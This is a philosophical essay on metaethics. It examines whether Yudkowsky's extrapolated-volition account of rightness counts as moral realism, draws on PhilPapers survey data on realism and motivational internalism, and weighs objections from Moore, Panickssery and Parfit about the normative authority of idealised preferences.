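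The proposed definition of "moral realism" is likely to mislead people, because it fits Pearce but hardly any academic realist. It excludes Boyd, Brink and Railton, who all call themselves realists, and probably also non-naturalists such as Enoch and Parfit, who claim that moral truths give us reasons but not that they would motivate every possible mind.

Yudkowsky remarks that he would have to be an error theorist if goodness required a power to compel every mind. This conditional is correct, and it is almost exactly Mackie's argument. Both agree that nothing could have such a power, so nothing would be good if goodness required it. Mackie accepts the requirement and concludes that nothing is good, whereas Yudkowsky is sure that some things are good and so rejects the requirement.

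His stated reason for rejecting the requirement is weak. He said he shouldn't respect his old confusion so much that he became indifferent between a universe of happiness and a universe of paperclips. But error theorists can love happiness and fight to protect it while thinking that the sentence "Happiness is good" is false, just as someone can love a painting without believing that beauty is an objective property. The comparison with heat rests on a better reason, which is that most of what people believe about goodness could still be true without the requirement.

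Yudkowsky also said he had *decided* not to be an error theorist, which is an odd way to talk about what a word means, but less odd if the meaning is partly unsettled. Lewis took this view in *Dispositional Theories of Value*. He thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, since nothing perfectly deserves the name "value", but that loosely speaking we can give the name to whatever deserves it well enough. He considered the choice between announcing that there are no values and carrying on as before to be largely a matter of temperament.

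Kalf starts from the view that moral judgements are in error, but reaches a similar position. He recommends that we keep making and believing these judgements, but remove the error by thinking of moral requirements as less authoritative than we do now. A community that followed this advice might talk about morality much as Arbital does. Kalf would say that its members had replaced a false theory with a true one, while Yudkowsky would say that they had come to understand what they had always meant.

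The conditional concerns only the most extreme requirement, that morality be able to compel every possible mind. EV has more trouble with Joyce's requirement that morality give everyone a reason to comply. Clippy acts wrongly in our sense of the word, but if that gives it no reason to stop, our "wrong" applies to Clippy the way the rules of the arena applied to Celadus. Rejecting compulsion doesn't answer Joyce, so a defender of EV has to show separately that this kind of authority is negotiable too.

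### What philosophers told PhilPapers

The commenter who called Yudkowsky a realist in 2025 also said that most realist theories reject internalism, by which he meant the claim that moral beliefs are inherently motivating. We can check whether most realists are externalists using the surveys of professional philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Ord's figures about realism came from the 2009 survey, which had 931 respondents. The 2020 percentages below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

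| Accepted or leaned towards | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 62.1% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 26.1% |
| Cognitivism | 65.7% | 69.3% |
| Non-cognitivism | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| Internalism about moral motivation | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Externalism about moral motivation | 29.8% | 39.3% |

PhilPapers warns against comparing these columns because the 2020 survey covered a different population and its percentages exclude people who skipped a question or didn't know the subject well enough. In a fairer comparison by PhilPapers, between similar groups of departments, internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6% and externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%.

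These totals make it unlikely that most realists are externalists. In 2009 there were 525 realists and about 277 externalists. Even if every externalist had been a realist, externalists would have made up only 53% of realists. They were a minority of realists if more than 14 of the 277 weren't realists, which is very likely because more than a quarter of the respondents were anti-realists. The 2020 totals give the same upper limit of about 53%.

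Many realists had no settled view about motivation, so externalists could still outnumber internalists among those who did. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers the 2009 survey, gives a correlation of 0.194 between realism and externalism, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If we treat each answer as a choice between two sides and ignore everyone who didn't choose, this implies that roughly 53% of realists and 32% of anti-realists were externalists. The calculation is crude, because respondents could also say whether they accepted a view or only leaned towards it, but it suggests that realists were split almost evenly. The commenter was talking about theories, and most published realist theories may be externalist, but the surveys didn't count theories.

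The other correlations in PhilPapers also suggest only a weak connection. Cognitivism correlated with externalism about moral motivation at 0.174, compared with 0.562 for cognitivism and realism. Externalism about moral motivation correlated slightly more strongly with externalism about mental content (0.218), a view about how thoughts get their subject matter, than with moral realism.

The questions defined neither "internalism" nor "realism", so we can't be sure what the respondents meant. According to the philosopher Crispin Wright, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* quotes, someone who claims to be a realist has probably said very little. In 2020, only 5.3% of the 1,024 people who answered a more detailed question accepted or leaned towards error theory. Few philosophers therefore draw Mackie's conclusion, but we can't infer from this whether the others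 think that moral facts don't need inescapable practical force or that some facts have it.

Better survey questions wouldn't remove the main limitation, because the fact that people hold two views together doesn't show that one implies the other. A single coherent theory that combined realism with externalism would show that realism doesn't imply judgement internalism, even if nobody believed the theory. If Joyce is right about what "wrong" means, Boyd, Brink and Railton have described something other than wrongness, however many philosophers agree with them.

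## Why idealised preferences should have authority

Joyce asks what reason a murderer has to do what is right if he doesn't care about it. A similar question arises for people who do care. Suppose a trustworthy AI extrapolates your decision-making and tells you that your extrapolated self would favour giving up beef. According to EV, you have learned that eating beef is wrong. But you might believe the AI's report and still wonder whether you ought to do what your extrapolated self would favour. A fact has normative authority if it can settle what someone ought to do, rather than merely describe what they would want or motivate them.

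### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore noticed that some questions answer themselves. Nobody who understands the words needs to ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. But we can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, and Moore thought that the same would be true whatever natural property we put in place of pleasantness. Arbital turns his argument against EV, and in terms of rightness it goes as follows:

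1. If "right" means "favoured by my extrapolated volition", then it is trivial to ask whether what my extrapolated volition favours is right.
2. It isn't trivial to ask this.
3. So "right" doesn't mean "favoured by my extrapolated volition".

Arbital rejects the first premise. Working out which function our sense of rightness approximates takes a lot of thought, so we shouldn't expect the answer to look obvious as soon as we hear it.

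Muehlhauser gives a different reply in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*. He says that what people mean by "good" is an enormous function whose structure they can't see, so any simple formula such as "good means pleasant" leaves something out, and whether pleasant things are good remains an open question. This explains well why Moore's own examples sound open. It helps EV less, because "what my extrapolated volition favours" is also a simple formula, even though what it picks out is complex. If EV is correct, this formula leaves nothing out, but the question still sounds open, so a defender also needs Arbital's reply.

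### The paradox of analysis

Moore's first premise would rule out far more than EV. An analysis with the same meaning as the word it analyses seems to tell us nothing, and one with a different meaning is false, so no analysis could be both correct and informative. C. H. Langford named this the paradox of analysis in a 1942 essay about Moore.

The usual solution is that people can know how to use a word without knowing how to define it. A child can recognise circles long before she learns that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few can state the rule they are following. A correct account of what we already do can therefore surprise us, and EV could be such an account.

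EV differs from the circle in one way. Once the child understands the definition of a circle and has tried it on a few shapes, she stops wondering whether it is correct. Philosophers have considered naturalist definitions of "right" for over a century, and many who understand them still find Moore's question open.

Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton suggested an explanation in *Toward Fin de siècle Ethics* (1992). When we call something good, we seem to be saying something that should guide action. But for any natural property, we can imagine a clear-headed person who knows that an act has the property and doesn't see that as a reason to do it. If they are right, the question may stay open because it is partly about what to do, which a definition doesn't settle.

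So Moore hasn't shown that EV is wrong about the meaning of "right", but there may be a second question that EV doesn't answer. The two questions separate in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, where Muehlhauser lets people stipulate what they mean by moral words. Suppose you stipulate that "good" means whatever maximises well-being. If somebody asks whether maximising well-being is good, you can fairly answer that it is, because that is what you mean by the word. But if they wanted to know whether to devote their life to maximising well-being, your definition hasn't helped, and they can ask again without using the word "good".

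### Panickssery's dilemma

Arjun Panickssery pressed the second question in a LessWrong discussion of EV, CEV and ideal-observer theories. (The discussion refers to what Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had written about Vladimir Putin's CEV, so it is presumably later than *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*.) He objects that these theories face a dilemma:

- If the idealised person has extra moral knowledge, the theory is circular. It explains what is right by what someone would favour if they knew what was right.
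- If the idealised person has only more non-moral knowledge and better reasoning, the theory describes what someone would want, and it remains an open question whether that would be good.

Panickssery doesn't believe in moral realism. He suspects that people like idealising theories because these let them keep talking as if there were stance-independent moral facts. He may be wrong about their motives, but the dilemma doesn't depend on them. We can test the dilemma on each of EV's directions of extrapolation.

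The first is knowledge. If the extra knowledge included facts about what is right, EV would be circular, so the knowledge must be of ordinary facts. When Fred, who wanted the diamond, learns that it is in box B, whatever authority his wish for it had extends to opening box B, but the information doesn't give the wish itself any authority. Information can also change what people want in ways that seem irrelevant to what they should want. Gibbard suggested, as an objection to Brandt, that if you dwelt vividly on what was going on inside your companions' digestive systems, you might never want to have dinner with them again. This wouldn't show that you had been wrong to enjoy their company.

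The second direction is considering more arguments and judging which are valid. An argument can be valid in the logician's sense and still be terrible: "Only people from my country matter, and she is a foreigner, so she doesn't matter." We would need moral knowledge to exclude this argument on the ground that its first premise is false. Arbital instead relies on the standards the person would endorse for telling good arguments from bad ones. This avoids the circularity of assuming moral knowledge, but somebody might endorse bad standards, and we can then ask why their endorsement should count for anything.

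The third direction is reflectivity. Facts about your own bitterness towards people who wear green shoes are ordinary psychological facts, so self-knowledge isn't circular. Self-control is more difficult, and Arbital's description of it is normative, since it concerns which parts of the self "normatively get to control" the others. In Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery but believes that this is stealing. He decides to turn Jim in, but can't do it when the moment comes. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described this in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. With more self-control, Huck would apparently have betrayed Jim. We could say that his sympathy ought to be in control, but we would say this because we know that slavery is wrong.

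A defender of EV can answer that more information and better arguments would have corrected Huck's principles, so that self-control would no longer do any harm. That is probably true of Huck, but it means that self-control improves only someone whose principles are already good, and we can't add that condition to EV without moral knowledge.

Panickssery's own example of circularity is a phrase from Yudkowsky's 2004 description of CEV, "more the people we wished we were". He says that wishing is an evaluative attitude, so the phrase brings moral values into the procedure. This seems too quick, because we can report that a gang member wishes he were more ruthless without having any opinion about ruthlessness. A theory can therefore refer to people's wishes without relying on moral knowledge. But the phrase still faces the other side of the dilemma. If the gang member became more like the person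 he wishes he were, he would be more ruthless, and it is hard to see why his wish should settle what he ought to do.

So EV can mostly avoid circularity by describing people's standards and wishes without assuming that they are good. Panickssery's objection about authority then applies to each improvement.

Idealising a community instead of a person doesn't help. Another participant suggested, following the philosopher C. S. Peirce, that moral truth is whatever a community of inquirers would agree on given unlimited time. Panickssery answered that people might converge on certain norms because those norms help societies survive, which doesn't make the norms good.

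### Taking only the steps you endorse

Habryka replies in the same discussion that people already want to defer to improved versions of themselves. Practically everyone agrees that they make better ethical judgements after enough sleep. He recommends that you list all the changes you could make to your beliefs and brain, start with those that look good from almost any point of view, and move on cautiously to riskier ones. You might keep a copy of your original self, check in with it from time to time and let it veto what you have become. Habryka expects that even a very conservative version of this process would take people a long way from where they started.

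This answers part of the objection. If you care about making good decisions and think you make worse ones when tired, you have a reason to sleep before deciding, and you don't need a theory of authority to see it. Habryka adds that if you grant that you ought to care about some things, and to care about them coherently, you ought to care about what they imply. The extrapolation gets its authority from the values you started with.

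Panickssery answers that sleep removes fatigue, a non-moral defect, and that removing it doesn't show that the rested person's judgements are good. This is true, but Habryka was only trying to explain why someone who already accepts some "oughts" should accept others, not why anyone should accept the first ones.

Long chains of steps raise another difficulty. If you make a hundred changes and endorse the next one at each stage, you still might not have endorsed the hundredth version of yourself at the start. Letting the original copy veto the result would prevent some disasters, but also some improvements. A slaveholder might well veto a version of himself that had become an abolitionist. If we require the copy to learn first why its successor changed, we have started extrapolating the copy too, and we need to know which changes to it we can trust.

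Habryka is also optimistic about where extrapolation would lead. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* questions the common belief that Putin would still do terrible things if he had everything he wanted, felt no threat to his power and could make himself wiser. This is relevant to whether we should fear his extrapolated volition being carried out. But when we call the outcome "not that bad", we are judging it by our own standards, not treating it as correct because his extrapolated volition favours it.

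### Is there a gap between "is" and "ought"?

Another participant, who defends Jackson's functionalism and reads EV in the same way, denied that there is anything left to explain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "I ought to do this" means the same as "Doing this is right".
2. "Doing this is right" means the same as "Our extrapolated volition favours doing this".
3. The last sentence is a description, and it is true or false like any other.
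4. So "I ought to do this" is also a description, and there is no gap between "is" and "ought".

The first step changes only the grammar. David Hume, who first complained about unexplained moves from "is" to "ought", would have wanted an explanation for "Doing this is right" too, even though it contains the word "is". The argument therefore depends on the second step, which is EV itself. (It refers to *our* extrapolated volition, so it is closer to what was earlier called the humanity reading.) If EV is correct, the conclusion follows. But someone who doubts that a description can have authority will doubt the second step for that reason, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

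The participant also made a better argument, comparing rightness with rationality. It is very hard to say what makes a belief rational, but few people conclude that there are no facts about which beliefs are rational, or that such facts must be mysterious. A critic who asks why you ought to do what your extrapolated volition favours could also ask why you ought to believe what the evidence supports. If we can trust evidence without answering the second question, perhaps we can trust extrapolation without answering the first.

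This comparison makes it difficult to reject moral authority while accepting every other kind. But it supports non-naturalists as much as reductionists, because facts about rational belief, if there are any, might be irreducible too. Terence Cuneo uses a similar comparison in *The Normative Web* (2007) to defend a realism that most naturalists would reject.

*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* states the reductionist's position more bluntly. Either "ought" ultimately refers to something in the world of mathematics and physics, in which case the gap is closed, or it refers to nothing. Someone who accepts this must choose between reductionism and error theory. Panickssery could accept it and choose error theory, because he thinks the available facts lack the authority that "ought" is supposed to have.

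### The special status of deliberation

Another participant sided with Panickssery for a different reason. Most people, if asked, will say that their moral preferences ought to be consistent and that their preferences are more valid after a good night's sleep and more thought. But they will also say that torturing their families would be immoral, and they won't say that avoiding it matters less than consistency. Consistency and reflection therefore look like some values among others. EV nevertheless uses reflection to determine what happens to all the other values, and the participant asked where this special status comes from.

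One possible answer is that people would see the importance of reflection if they reflected more. But this assumes that what people would think after more reflection is what counts. A religious believer could argue in the same way that people would see the authority of scripture if they studied it with more faith.

Some thoughtful people explicitly refuse to always defer to argument. Scott Alexander, reviewing William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, imagined a clever proof that his moral commitments required him to have his eyes pecked out by seagulls. He said he would not do it, and would look for other axioms. Habryka thinks this is wise. He denies that his procedure gives consistency priority, since you take a step towards consistency only if you endorse that step. But he thinks preferences must be minimally consistent, because otherwise they wouldn't be about anything.

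That minimal requirement seems right. If you want to go to Rome and also want to stay at home all year, you can't plan anything until you choose between them. But it doesn't follow that you should try to fit all your moral opinions into one system. Carlsmith doubts that the standards of science apply where there is nothing to be accurate about. He guesses that ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do, and that we shouldn't think of it as mapping anything.

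Carlsmith's suggestion offers a possible defence of deliberation. People can't decide what to do without thinking about their options, so deliberation is how they take justice and kindness into account when the two conflict, and not simply another value competing with them. Even someone who rejects deliberation in favour of loyalty has presumably thought about it and decided that loyalty matters more.

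But this defends only the deliberation that goes into actual decisions. EV refers to the result of deliberation with far more knowledge and arguments than anybody will ever have. You have to think at least a little about whether to eat beef, but you can easily decline to treat the conclusions of a much-altered self as final. A defender might add that more thought usually helps, as it seems to have done with slavery. That is a reason to trust moderate reflection, but we are using our present values to judge that it helped, and we have no record of how unlimited reflection turns out.

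CEV doesn't depend on deliberation having any special status. The participant who asked about it is fairly enthusiastic about CEV as a political project, because many people could support it and it seems less unfair than the alternatives. He suspects that the outcome would depend on arbitrary details of the process, which may be acceptable for a political compromise. But EV is an account of what is right, so it needs a better reason for following the outcome than that many people could live with it.

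### Parfit and Jackson

Derek Parfit thought that no theory like EV could provide such a reason. In *On What Matters*, he argues that natural facts can't be normative because the two kinds of fact are too different. Scientists discovered that heat is the motion of molecules, but heat couldn't have turned out to be a shade of blue. He thought that identifying what we ought to do with a psychological fact is the same kind of mistake as identifying heat with a shade of blue.

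In one of Parfit's examples, you are in a burning hotel and will die unless you jump into the canal below. You think that you must jump. According to one naturalist theory, you are thinking that jumping would best fulfil the desires you would have if you were fully informed. Parfit thought that this is a different thought, because a claim about how jumping is related to your desires is not yet a claim that you have a reason to jump.

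A naturalist can agree that the thoughts are different and say that they concern the same fact, just as the thought that the glass contains water and the thought that it contains H2O concern the same fact. Parfit anticipated this. Adapted to EV, his argument compares two sentences:

- What my extrapolated volition favours is right.
- What my extrapolated volition favours is what my extrapolated volition favours.

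Only the second sentence is trivial. But if being right just is being favoured by my extrapolated volition, both sentences attribute the same property to the same acts. Parfit asked where the extra information in the first one comes from. He had an answer for heat. "Heat" meant something like "whatever property melts solids, boils liquids and makes things feel hot", so people learned that molecular motion has the further property of having these effects. Parfit thought that the first sentence about EV could be informative in this way only if "right" also brought in a further property, and that this property would have to be normative.

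Moral functionalists can reply here, because they treat "right" much as Parfit treats "heat". On Jackson's view, the further property is filling the rightness role, which we can describe without moral words. A defender of EV could reply that people learn something about their own concept, namely that the function they have been approximating is the one that extrapolation would reveal. Either reply would explain how the first sentence can be informative, but would not satisfy Parfit about authority, since we can still ask why we ought to do what fills a role, or what is favoured by a function we approximate.

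Jackson defended reductionism against Parfit in a chapter of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), Peter Singer's edited collection of responses to Parfit's book. His earlier challenge also applies here. If an act will cause many deaths, an irreducible property of wrongness seems to add nothing to the case against it.

Parfit's best reply is that the deaths are the reason, and wrongness was never meant to be a further one. The normative truth is that the deaths count against the act, and somebody could know exactly how many people would die without knowing this. The two sides therefore agree about why we shouldn't do it, but disagree about what it is for something to count against an act and whether we can explain this in other terms.

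According to EV, roughly, the deaths count against the act because the speaker's extrapolated mind would treat them as doing so. Parfit thought even an ideally informed mind could fail to respond to a reason. He imagined someone who doesn't care about his own future agony and wouldn't start to care however carefully he thought about the facts. Theories that base reasons on informed desires imply that this person has no reason to avoid the agony, unless avoiding it would help him get something else he wants. Parfit found this unbelievable. EV is a theory of rightness and needn't imply anything about this man's reasons. But if he also didn't care about other people's agony, EV would imply, as it does in Victor's case, that he speaks truly when he says that ignoring their agony isn't wrong.

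Parfit wrote that if naturalism were true, he and others, including Sidgwick, would have wasted much of their lives. But if Jackson is right, people who spent their lives working out which acts are wrong were investigating something real, though not an irreducible property.

### What would count as an explanation

Jackson and Parfit would disagree about what counts as an explanation of authority. A reductionist explains it by describing what people are doing when they treat a consideration as settling a question, as Jackson and Pettit do in their account of how moral language helps people settle competing claims. Once we understand this practice and know which facts it picks out, the reductionist thinks there is nothing more to explain about why those facts matter in it. If someone still asks why they ought to pull a child out of a pond, the reductionist's answer is that the child will otherwise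 drown.

Parfit would say that this explains why people *regard* certain facts as authoritative, and we could give the same kind of explanation for the rules of duelling. He would ask whether the facts really count in favour of what people take them to favour, and he thought only another normative claim could answer that.

One clear advantage of non-naturalism is that Parfit can dismiss the question of why we ought to do what we have most reason to do. He doesn't define reasons in other terms, so he has no definition for us to question in the way we can question EV's.

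But this states that some facts have authority without explaining why they do. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard complains that when someone asks why morality should have any claim on them, realists of this kind just insist that it does. Parfit can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that it is better to stop at a truth about reasons than to replace it with a truth about psychology. A reductionist can also say that explanations have to stop somewhere. If it is acceptable to stop at "Agony is bad, and nothing further makes it so", it is hard to see why it isn't acceptable to stop at "This is what I was asking about when I asked what was right."

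Panickssery's dilemma also applies to non-naturalism. Explaining authority in normative terms presupposes it, and explaining it in other terms seems to leave it out. Parfit avoids this only by declining to explain authority, and error theorists avoid it by denying that there is any. The dilemma is therefore not a reason to prefer non-naturalism to EV. It does challenge defenders of EV who want to say both that rightness is a computable function of one's own mind and that the function's output has an authority beyond what one's own concerns can give it.
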